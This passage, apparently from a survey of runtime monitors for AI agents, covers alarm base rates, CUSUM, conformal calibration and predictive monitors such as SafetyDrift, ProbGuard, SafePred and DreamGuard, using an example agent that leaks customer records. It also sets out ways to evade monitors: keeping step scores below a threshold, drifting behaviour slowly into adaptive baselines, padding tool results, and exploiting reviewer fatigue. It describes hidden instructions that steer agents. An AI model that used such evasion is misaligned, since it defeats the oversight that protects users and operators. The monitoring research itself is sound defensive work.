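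Reducing false positives helps more than catching the last few attacks. In the million-action example, perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 1.8 per cent. Abbasi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They ran it on recorded AgentDojo runs with two different models:

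| Model behind the monitor | Hijacked runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms real if 2% of runs are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The advantage did not carry over to the simulated runs, where the Claude version flagged more harmless runs than the Llama version did.

A monitor can be worth using even if few of its alarms are real. In the million-action example, an alarm means a 0.9 per cent chance of harm, which is above the feedback agent's limit for a pause and below its limit for a shutdown. Pausing on every alarm would waste about $200,000 on false alarms, while the 90 leaks that trigger real alarms would cost $4.5 million. The pauses would save more than they cost if reviewers stopped more than about 4.4 per cent of those leaks. Anthropic's testers stopped about 5 per cent of dangerous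 commands after 50 or more prompts, so even with tired reviewers the pauses might save slightly more than they cost.

False alarms can therefore weaken the response to real ones. Turan simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then became less so. When every action went to this reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when only 64 per cent of actions were sent for review. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding a harmful request among harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. The same number of requests did not make the attack succeed under a policy that sent 26 per cent. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even before they tired.

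The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) flags 10 per cent of good runs. Only a quarter of its alerts would therefore be correct if 5 per cent of runs failed, and only 6 per cent if 1 per cent failed. The paper therefore recommends setting the alert threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle.

A second check on each alarm could reduce the work of reviewing alarms. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made its errors independently, about 45 per cent of the alarms that passed both would be real, though detection would fall from 90 to 81 per cent. Detection can fall much further with real monitors. Dubey first simulated this arrangement by assuming that the second check, a language model, would catch 90 per cent of failures. The arrangement kept 82 per cent of the detections that checking every step would have produced.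 A real model caught only 55 per cent of failures, and using that figure in the simulation reduced the share to 43 per cent. The real model and the first monitor also missed different failures, so requiring both to agree would discard failures that only one could detect.

### Adding up weak evidence

A limit on single steps can miss a run in which every step looks slightly suspicious. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

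S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the risk score at step t, S_t is the running total, which starts at zero, and k is an allowance for ordinary risk. Scores above k raise the total, and scores below k lower it. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long harmless stretch cannot offset a later harmful one. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page.

Suppose a monitor gives the feedback agent's four steps the scores below, with k set at 0.3 and an alarm when the total exceeds 0.5.

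| Step | Score | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customer records | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.3, raised to zero | 0 |
| Read customers' emails | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Save the material to a file | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Send the summary by email | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.6 |

The alarm fires at step four, and the harness can still hold the email if the monitor scores each action before it runs. A single-step limit of 0.7 would never fire. Lowering it to 0.55 would catch the email, which scored 0.6, but would also stop every other action with that score, including those with nothing suspicious before them.

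The choice of k, the amount subtracted from each step's score, matters as much as the alarm level. If k is 0.30 and harmless steps score 0.35 on average, the total rises by an average of 0.05 per step, so even a harmless run will eventually set off the alarm. If k is too high, the total may never reach the alarm level even when steps are harmful. An attacker who knows k can also keep every step's score just below it.

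Dubey built a monitor of this kind and tested it on runs from a collection of 2,823 agent runs, many of which had faults inserted for the study. The monitor learns from successful runs to predict the next step, measures how far the actual step differs from the prediction, and adds up the differences. It detected odd behaviour far better than false content. Depending on the dataset, it caught between 48 and 100 per cent of loops, but at most 20 per cent of cases in which the agent received the wrong document.

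A monitor that accumulates evidence across steps needs time to detect a failure. When at least nine steps followed a fault, Dubey's monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler one with no memory of earlier steps. When three or fewer steps followed, its advantage was 9 points. The monitors differed in other ways too, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap. On a set of 1,882 runs collected by other researchers, with the limit set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8 per cent of failures. In 61 per cent of the failures in that set, the run ended within three steps of the fault. The feedback agent's leak took four steps, which would leave a monitor similarly little time.

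### Setting the limit from safe runs

An operator who cannot get a calibrated probability can use conformal calibration to set a limit from known safe runs. The operator records the highest score in each safe run, sorts these scores and places the limit near the top. With 99 safe runs and the limit at the fifth-highest score, a new safe run has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, because its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this method to set alarms for robots.

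Taking the highest score in each run matters because an agent has many chances to set off a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5 per cent false positive rate per step gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps.

The 5 per cent figure is an average over possible sets of safe runs, and an unlucky set could produce a limit that raises more false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of safe runs will raise an alarm, an operator needs at least 59 safe runs, with the limit set at their highest score. If more than 5 per cent of safe runs exceeded that limit, the chance that none of the 59 would do so is below 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent requires 299 runs, so the low rates needed when harms are rare require much more data.

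The guarantee on false alarms holds whatever the quality of the score. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves a similar result for interventions in a model's text and notes that a poor score only requires a more lenient threshold. But the guarantee does not ensure that harmful runs are detected. A random score could also keep false alarms to 5 per cent, but it would catch only about 5 per cent of harmful runs.

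*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on maths solutions by a small language model and found that detection depended heavily on which score was used. With false alarms at about 30 per cent, scores from a separate checking model caught over 90 per cent of wrong solutions, while the small model's own confidence caught about half. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits on average, but the safe examples and the test examples came from the same datasets.

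The method assumes that a new safe run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Gao tested this assumption on AgentDojo, using different user tasks to set the limit and to test it. With two monitors, limits meant to keep false alarms to 10 per cent produced rates of 18.7 and 20.0 per cent. Another monitor ranked individual attempts well, but with its limit set for 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task, so these rates do not apply to single runs.

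### Baselines that go out of date

The SANS and AWS guidance recommends monitoring the highest-risk agents first and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. It also advises against reusing baselines built for people, because an AI coding tool that runs many processes at once can look like an attack when it is working normally. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents keep running during those 30 days. The data could also include undetected harm. If the feedback agent had leaked records every week that month, another leak would look normal.

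A month of data may also stop being useful when a company switches to a new model. Dubey set a monitor's limits using runs by Qwen 2.5, then applied them to Llama 3.1 doing matching tasks with the same tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs and was about as good as chance at telling failures from successes. It worked well again after Dubey recalibrated it on Llama's runs.

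New tools can have a similar effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools a detector knew, its false positive rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent. The rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent for another detector that had been trained with some tool names randomly hidden, so developers can train a monitor to handle some changes.

AWS recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. These would need less manual recalibration, but an attacker who changed an agent's behaviour slowly enough could make the new behaviour part of the baseline. Attackers can also manipulate what a monitor measures. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text containing each hidden instruction, one detector's detection rate fell from 77 to 3 per cent, because the detector had learned to associate short tool results with attacks. They did not test whether the longer text would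 still have fooled the agent.

Exact checks, where possible, need no baseline. Dubey wrote checks that recalculated an agent's totals from the tool results it had received. They caught 60 per cent of failures with no false alarms in 63 good runs, while the monitor caught 54 per cent and wrongly flagged 11 of the good runs. Such checks suit tasks with a number to verify. The feedback agent's summary has no total to recalculate, so its operator would still need a rule about customer data or a risk score.

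## Predicting violations with Markov models

Predictive monitoring acts on what an agent is likely to do next as well as what it has already done. SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, two monitors for AI agents, use Markov chains to estimate the likelihood of future actions.

### States, transitions and absorption

A Markov chain describes something that moves between a fixed set of states, one step at a time, on the assumption that each move has a set probability that depends only on the current state. A transition matrix is a table of these probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each possible next state, so every row adds up to 1. Researchers can estimate the matrix for an agent by recording many runs and counting the moves. If 130 of 1,000 recorded steps from state A lead to state B, the estimated probability of that move is 0.13.

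An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves. SafetyDrift treats a violation as absorbing because nobody can take back a leaked file.

### How SafetyDrift describes an agent

Dhodapkar and Pishori summarise an agent's run so far in three values:

- data exposure: the most sensitive data the agent has touched (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials)
- tool power: the most powerful kind of tool it has used (reading, writing files, running code or using the network)
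- reversibility: whether anyone could undo its latest action fully, partly or not at all

Data exposure and tool power can rise during a run but never fall. An agent that has read a password file stays at the highest exposure even if it spends the next ten steps on public web pages. The current state therefore records some of the run's history, which makes the Markov assumption easier to defend.

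The three values have 60 combinations, and twelve rules sort them into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent reaches the violated level when it has accessed sensitive data or credentials, has used the network, and takes an irreversible action. If the action were reversible, the agent would be at the critical level instead.

The feedback agent would skip two of the levels. Looking up internal records leaves it at safe. Reading customers' emails, which contain personal details, raises it to mild, and saving a working file keeps it there. Sending the email then takes it straight to violated.

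### The chance of a violation within h steps

The estimated matrix below comes from 2,375 moves in 285 runs.

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

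The chance that an agent at level i commits a violation within h steps is

[P^h]_(i,VIOLATED)

Here P^h is the matrix raised to the power h, and the subscript picks out the entry in row i and the violated column. The multiplication adds up the probabilities of all possible routes. From the mild level, for example, an agent can reach a violation within two steps by going there directly (0.13), by staying at mild for one step first (0.74 × 0.13), or by passing through the elevated level (0.13 × 0.07). These probabilities sum to about 24 per cent.

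The critical level is easy to check by hand, because an agent there can only stay put or commit a violation. The chance of a violation within five steps is

1 − 0.93^5 ≈ 0.304

or about 30 per cent. Dhodapkar and Pishori report 29.5 per cent, and rounding can explain the difference, since a 0.9325 chance of staying put would give their figure. The single-step estimate is itself uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 10 per cent, which over five steps becomes 23 to 41 per cent.

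The matrix gives agents at the mild level a 46.3 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, which is higher than the chance for agents at the critical level. This is because the matrix pools very different kinds of work. A large share of the agents at the mild level were doing communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while agents at the critical level were spread across every kind of task. When the researchers fitted a separate matrix to each type of task, higher levels carried higher risk.

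### The test on simulated tasks

Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 tasks, ten each in data handling, system administration, communication and code debugging. Each task had three to five simulated tools, files of varying sensitivity, and planned opportunities for a violation. An agent running on Claude Sonnet carried out each task several times, producing 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. The researchers fitted the chains to 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation.

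At each step, a classifier reads the agent's proposed action and updates the state. The monitor then looks up the chance of a violation for that state and type of task, and intervenes if that chance exceeds an alarm level the operator has chosen.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for network tools and risky code | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
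| Claude Haiku with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

On average, SafetyDrift's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation, and most came two to seven steps before. The test set was small, so the 95 per cent intervals are wide: 83 to 99 per cent for detection and 5 to 27 per cent for false positives.

The comparison probably makes the simpler monitors look worse than they are. SafetyDrift counts a violation only if the agent uses the network, so a filter for network tools should catch nearly every violation by the final step. The paper attributes the filter's low score to alarms that often came too late, which suggests an alarm on the violating step earned little or no credit. In practice, a filter that checks an email before it is sent can still stop it.

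The claim that SafetyDrift runs more than 60,000 times faster than the model judges also needs qualification. Looking up a probability takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, but fixed rules can classify only about 85 per cent of steps, and Claude Haiku classifies the rest. If each Haiku call takes 588 milliseconds, as the single-step judge does, the average is about 88 milliseconds per step, which is still much faster than calling a model for every step.

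### How much the task type explains

Violation rates differed enormously between types of task.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 (100%) | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) | 56–67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) | Under 5% from any level |
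| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) | Under 5% from any level |

Dhodapkar and Pishori define a "point of no return" as a level at which the chance of a violation within five steps is more than 85 per cent. They found such levels only in communication tasks. The name is misleading, since an operator can still stop an agent at that point.

These differences may account for the monitor's entire detection result. The researchers split the runs so that each type of task and each outcome kept its share in the test set, which should therefore have contained about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. That leaves 2 violations and 30 harmless runs among the technical tasks. A crude rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, and nothing else, would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7 per cent) and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 harmless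 runs (11.8 per cent), the same rates as SafetyDrift's.

Judging by the estimated probabilities, the monitor seems to work in much this way. SafetyDrift did best with alarm levels of about 40 to 50 per cent. The estimated probability is above that range for every state in a data-handling task and far below it for every state in a technical task. The model judges had no record of how often each type of task had ended badly, which was the most useful information in the test.

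The chain can still help an operator decide when to intervene. SafetyDrift typically raises its alarm when an agent reaches the mild level, whereas a rule based on the task type would have to interrupt at the start or not at all. But the monitor also depends on somebody classifying the task correctly. If somebody classified the feedback task as system administration, the estimated risk would stay below 5 per cent while the agent read the emails and sent the records. The researchers did not measure how often tasks would be misclassified or how much this would reduce detection.

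A second model, Claude Haiku, had similar violation rates in a test of 19 runs, about five for each type of task. Both models come from Anthropic.

### What counts as a violation

SafetyDrift uses the same rules to define its states and to decide which runs contain a violation. Its monitor therefore predicts when an agent will meet the rules' definition of a violation, not when it will cause harm. Any mistake in the rules affects the predictions and the labels they are tested against in the same way, so the test cannot reveal it. For *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two people review new labels for every step before training a different monitor on the same runs.

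The most serious problem is that SafetyDrift cannot recognise a clean email. If a communication agent reads sensitive material and then sends the email its user asked for, SafetyDrift always counts a violation, even if the email is harmless. This may be why all 100 communication runs count as violations. It also penalises the model judges, because a judge that correctly passed a clean email would appear to have missed a leak.

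### Why eventual violation is certain in the model

Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that every agent will commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from how they built the chain, in which a violation is the only absorbing state, every other level has some chance of leading to a higher one, and no state represents a finished task. The same conclusion would hold even for code debugging, where 65 of 67 runs ended without a violation.

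According to the matrix, an agent would take 11 to 14 steps on average to reach a violation, depending on its starting level, but real agents stop when they finish their work. The average run lasted 8.3 steps, and 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. The paper recommends using the chance of a violation within the expected length of the task instead.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the chain two absorbing states, success and failure. Suppose that at each step a critical agent has a 7 per cent chance of a violation, a 10 per cent chance of finishing safely and an 83 per cent chance of continuing. Its chance of ever committing a violation is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.10), or about 41 per cent instead of 100. The chance of a violation within five steps falls from 30 to 25 per cent.

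TraceToChain, the software introduced in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, also tests whether a Markov chain suits the recorded runs. It checks whether adding the previous state improves the model enough to justify the extra complexity, and whether the predicted finishing times match those in runs not used to fit the model. On seven sets of controlled runs, the predicted success rates were within about 5 percentage points of the observed ones. The method has not yet been tested on full step-by-step records from the main agent benchmarks.

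SafetyDrift's data do not satisfy the Markov assumption. A statistical test rejected it, and accuracy at predicting the next level rose from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent when the model used the previous level as well as the current one. In the published matrix, staying at the current level is always the most likely outcome, so the model with 75.3 per cent accuracy makes the same predictions as one that always predicts no change.

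The monitor caught the same share of violations and flagged the same share of harmless runs with or without the extra memory. The researchers take this as support for the simpler model. One would also expect this result if the monitor's predictions depended mostly on the task type.

### How ProbGuard builds its states

In *Pro2Guard*, Wang and Sun (2025) describe a more general monitor, which they later renamed ProbGuard. It replaces fixed levels of data and tools with predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the current situation. In one example, a household robot is in an unsafe state if a metal fork is inside a microwave and the microwave is on. These two predicates give four states, and a fifth represents a finished task, so the robot may finish without reaching the unsafe state.

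When the robot starts its task, the chain gives a 4 per cent chance that it will ever reach the unsafe state. Once the fork is inside the microwave, the chance rises to 34 per cent. If the user allows a risk of at most 5 per cent, ProbGuard intervenes before the robot switches the microwave on.

Some dangerous moves are so rare that they never occur in the recorded runs, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero. ProbGuard therefore uses Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation of every possible move:

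estimated chance of moving from i to j = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of recorded moves from i, and k_i is the number of states that can follow i. If the recordings contain 30 moves from a state with three possible successors, and none was the dangerous move, that move's estimated probability is 1/33, or about 3 per cent. Impossible moves keep a probability of zero.

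During a run, ProbGuard estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below a limit, θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In one example, a robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction, and the agent can then turn off the stove. In another mode, ProbGuard halts the run instead.

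Each calculation takes about 430 milliseconds, but ProbGuard can store the answers for every state in advance. Checking an action then takes 5 to 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states. The number of states can double with each new predicate, so a long list of predicates would be a problem.

### Warnings and halts in household tasks

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs. The last two columns below compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

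| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Fall in unsafe rate | Fall in completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the unmonitored agent's task completion. Halting the agent at the same θ prevented almost all unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work.

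The halting results suggest that ProbGuard's predictions separate dangerous runs from safe ones better than chance, but not by a wide margin. At θ = 0.9, ProbGuard stopped about 94 per cent of the runs that would have become unsafe and about 82 per cent of those that would have succeeded. At θ = 0.5, the figures were 47 and 31 per cent. Warning the agent instead of halting it reduced completion much less at the same θ, perhaps because the agent could recognise many warnings as false alarms and carry on.

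Most of the improvement from warnings seems to have come from agents leaving tasks unfinished rather than finding a safe way to finish them. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed runs add up to 100 per cent, so every run was apparently one or the other. With warnings, they add up to 62 per cent, and the remaining 38 per cent presumably did no harm but did not complete the task. That is the right result if the task is to heat a fork in a microwave, but a company that wanted its customer feedback summarised would still need the summary.

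Wang and Sun also compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system by some of the same researchers. ProbGuard used 12.05 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text a language model processes, because it stopped unsafe runs sooner.

### Driving tests against REDriver

The second set of tests ran Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. Traffic rules often include a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of meeting a yellow light. For these rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and treats it running out as a violation.

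Wang and Sun compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. REDriver works in raw units such as speed and distance, so the same alarm level can be strict for one rule and lax for another. ProbGuard uses a probability, which has the same scale for every rule. The table shows the average warning time in seconds for seven scenarios.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver, most sensitive setting |
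|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first situation | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Red light, second situation | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, third situation | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, first situation | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Collision, second situation | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Safe runs flagged | 0% | 100% | Not reported |

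The paper's most striking figure, a warning 38.66 seconds before a collision, comes from a setting that flagged every safe run. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would also give long warnings. At θ = 0.5, ProbGuard still flagged 75 per cent of safe runs.

At θ = 0.3, where it raised no false alarms, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's most sensitive setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. One of its warnings came a hundredth of a second before the violation, although a check takes about a tenth of a second. ProbGuard did better against REDriver's middle setting, which gave no warning in three scenarios. The paper does not report how often REDriver flags safe runs, so it is unclear which of its settings is the fair comparison.

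### What 30 runs can guarantee

ProbGuard can offer a statistical guarantee that its estimates are "probably approximately correct":

P(|estimated probability − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang and Sun set ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, so an estimate must be within 10 percentage points of the truth with at least 95 per cent confidence. They calculate that the driving chains need between 185 and 1,016 runs to meet this standard, but they collected 30 per scenario.

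The lower figure matches a standard formula for estimating a single probability from n independent runs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 30 runs, the same formula guarantees only that the estimate is within about 25 percentage points of the true value. In the stove example, ProbGuard intervened because of the 4-point gap between 0.86 and 0.9, so a 25-point error could easily reverse the decision.

A stronger guarantee, which covers the whole chain and uses smoothing, cannot be achieved for driving. The car stays in the same state more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the predictions depend on extremely rare moves. Suppose that at each step a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving its state safely and the same chance of crashing. The chance of an eventual crash is then 50 per cent. If the estimated chance of crashing at each step were 2 in 100,000 instead, the predicted chance of an eventual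 crash would be 67 per cent. The researchers therefore used plain counts for driving and accepted a guarantee that covers only the property they check.

Small errors matter less in household tasks, where a robot moves steadily from one stage to the next. But the stronger guarantee would still require between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and the household chains also had only 30 runs. Wang and Sun acknowledge the shortfall and present their tests as evidence that the monitor is useful with little data. They also point out that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of predicates. More runs will not help, for example, if no predicate records whether the stove is on.

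### From kitchens and cars to computers

Neither of ProbGuard's test domains is a computer system with files, credentials and network connections. Apollo is not a language-model agent, since it combines neural networks with hand-written control rules. The driving tests show that the method can work with different kinds of decision-maker, but they are weak evidence of how well it would predict an AI agent's next steps on a company's servers. SafetyDrift's tasks involved files and email, but only simulated ones.

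Adapting ProbGuard to a new domain took about 200 to 250 lines of code. For the feedback agent, a company could write predicates for whether the agent has read customer records, whether its draft email contains personal details, and whether the recipient is outside the company. A predicate can use a program that reads the draft, so ProbGuard could recognise a clean email, which SafetyDrift cannot do.

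Collecting enough runs would be harder. If the company summarised its feedback once a week, it would need more than three and a half years to record 185 runs. It would probably change the agent's model several times in that time, and Dubey's results suggest that the older runs could then be a poor guide. The company could simulate the task to get data sooner, but the estimates would depend on how closely the simulation matched its real customers, files and mail system.

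## Predicting consequences with learned models

A Markov monitor can predict only the harms that its designer has written into its states. SafetyDrift, for example, counts a violation only if the agent has touched sensitive data. An agent can upgrade a computer's copy of Python without touching any, so SafetyDrift would predict no violation even if the upgrade broke other programs. ProbGuard could cover this case, but somebody would first have to think of it and write a predicate for it.

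A world model predicts what state will follow from a given action. Developers can train one on examples, or use a language model that has already learned how much software behaves. A guardrail can then evaluate a proposed action by its likely result, without anyone having to list the possible states in advance. A language model's forecast is harder to check than a Markov chain's probability, because it has no record of past transitions for an operator to look up.

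### SafePred: forecasts in words

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In its main example, an agent is setting up a software project that needs a different version of Python, and it proposes to change the version the operating system uses. The project would then run, so a check on the immediate result would probably approve the change. But the change could break package managers and other services that depend on the system's Python, and repairing them could mean reinstalling the operating system. The agent should have created a virtual environment, a separate Python installation for that one project.

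SafePred's world model is an ordinary language model with a long prompt. For each proposed action, the prompt contains:

- a description of the current screen
- the action
- the user's task
- a set of safety policies
- up to seven recent steps
- the agent's current plan

A language model extracts the policies from safety documents beforehand. SafePred adds a general policy against actions that lead away from the user's goal.

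The world model then writes two predictions. The short-term one describes what will change on the screen. For the Python upgrade, this might be a terminal message reporting a successful installation. The long-term one describes the effect on the rest of the task, including any damage that would be hard to undo, such as a broken package manager. Chen and colleagues do not simulate the future step by step, because errors would build up from one predicted screen to the next, and an attacker could change the real screen at any point.

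The same model lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score, r. If A is the set of actions the agent is considering, it may choose only from

A_safe = {a ∈ A : r(a) ≤ τ}

where τ is the limit, set at 0.7 in the paper's worked cases. If no action qualifies, the world model explains the predicted harm and suggests a safer route. The agent revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

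The score is a crude measure of severity. In one worked case, an agent was about to email details of its task to a stranger, following an instruction in a document. In another, the agent merely kept clicking the same bookmark button. Both actions scored 0.8, as did the risky actions in the other two cases. An operator could not use scores like these to choose τ based on how much harm false alarms and misses would do.

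### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks in which the agent may encounter hidden instructions or make dangerous mistakes, and on WASP, which hides instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages. They compared SafePred with a general safety warning in the agent's prompt, with the full policies in the prompt, and with HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against policies and gives feedback but makes no forecast.

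In the table, "complied" is the share of tasks in which a language model judged that the agent broke no policy. The costs come from OS-Harm.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed | Tokens per task | Time, compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% | 133,000 | 1.0× |
| General warning | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% | 116,000 | 1.0× |
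| Policies in prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% | 142,000 | 1.0× |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% | 159,000 | 3.0× |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 248,000 | 3.0× |

The percentages imply 100 OS-Harm tasks, so SafePred complied in only four more than an agent given a one-off warning. SafePred's advantage in task completion was larger. Both methods made the agent safer, but it completed fewer tasks with the warning and more with SafePred.

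On OS-Harm, the unprotected agent already complied in every browser, spreadsheet and presentation task. SafePred's largest gain was in the email program Thunderbird, where compliance rose from 63.6 to 100 per cent. The WASP results also varied by setting:

| WASP setting | No guardrail: complied / completed | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, plain-text instruction | 57.1% / 57.1% | 90.5% / 90.5% | 100% / 100% |
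| GitHub, instruction in a link | 38.1% / 28.6% | 90.5% / 33.3% | 95.2% / 90.5% |
| Reddit, plain-text instruction | 66.7% / 90.5% | 100% / 85.7% | 100% / 100% |
| Reddit, instruction in a link | 57.1% / 76.2% | 81.0% / 95.2% | 95.2% / 100% |

SafePred completed 18 more WASP tasks than HarmonyGuard, and 12 of those came from the GitHub tasks with links.

Much of SafePred's advantage may come from its advice to the agent rather than its forecasts. In a separate test, several guardrails labelled recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which makes no forecasts, 89.4 per cent. The OpenAI model wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of safe steps, compared with SafePred's 4.5 per cent. In the main tests, the agent proposed only one action at a time, so SafePred could not choose between candidates and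 could only send the agent back to try again.

There is little evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, which is its main purpose. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks carried a long-term risk, and the unprotected agent complied with policy in 41 of them. SafePred complied in all 44. The agent with the general warning did too, but it finished only one task.

Chen and colleagues report that SafePred completed 35.0 per cent of the 44 long-term tasks. This is the same as its overall percentage, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 equals 35.0 per cent. Subtracting its short-term successes from its total successes leaves 11 long-term tasks, or 25 per cent, one task more than the unprotected agent completed.

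### DreamGuard: a running summary of the run

Having a language model write out a forecast before every action is slow. *SafeMCP* (2026), which uses look-ahead reasoning to regulate an agent's power, also takes this approach, and Lin and colleagues object that such systems can require a lot of computation. Their own guardrail, DreamGuard, writes no text and takes about 25 milliseconds per call. In their tests, SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds.

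DreamGuard summarizes the run in a fixed-length list of numbers, so each step of a long run takes no more computation than a step of a short one. A small language model converts the user's instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into numbers. A recurrent network, which carries its memory from one step to the next, then predicts what the summary will be after the action. The network first learns to predict what the agent will observe next, then learns which predicted summaries are dangerous.

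DreamGuard derives two scores from the predicted summary. The first estimates whether the proposed action is itself a hazard, and the second whether the run is building towards one. In training, the target for the second score is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before the hazard, about 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps.

Since the second score can jump around, DreamGuard smooths it in two ways. One average covers the whole run but gives older steps less weight, and the other covers only the last few steps. A formula called a noisy-or combines both averages with the immediate-hazard score:

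S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃r)

Here h is the immediate-hazard score, m is the long average, r is the recent average, and the w's are weights. With weights of 1 and scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4,

S = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.76

Several moderate warnings can therefore add up to a strong one. However, a noisy-or gives a true probability only if its inputs are independent, and both averages come from the same score. If that score stayed at 0.4 and the immediate hazard h were zero, the combined score S would be 0.64. DreamGuard partly corrects for this by setting its limits through conformal calibration, which compares S with equally inflated scores from safe runs. It blocks an action when h reaches one limit and holds it when S reaches another.

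### Early warnings on recorded runs

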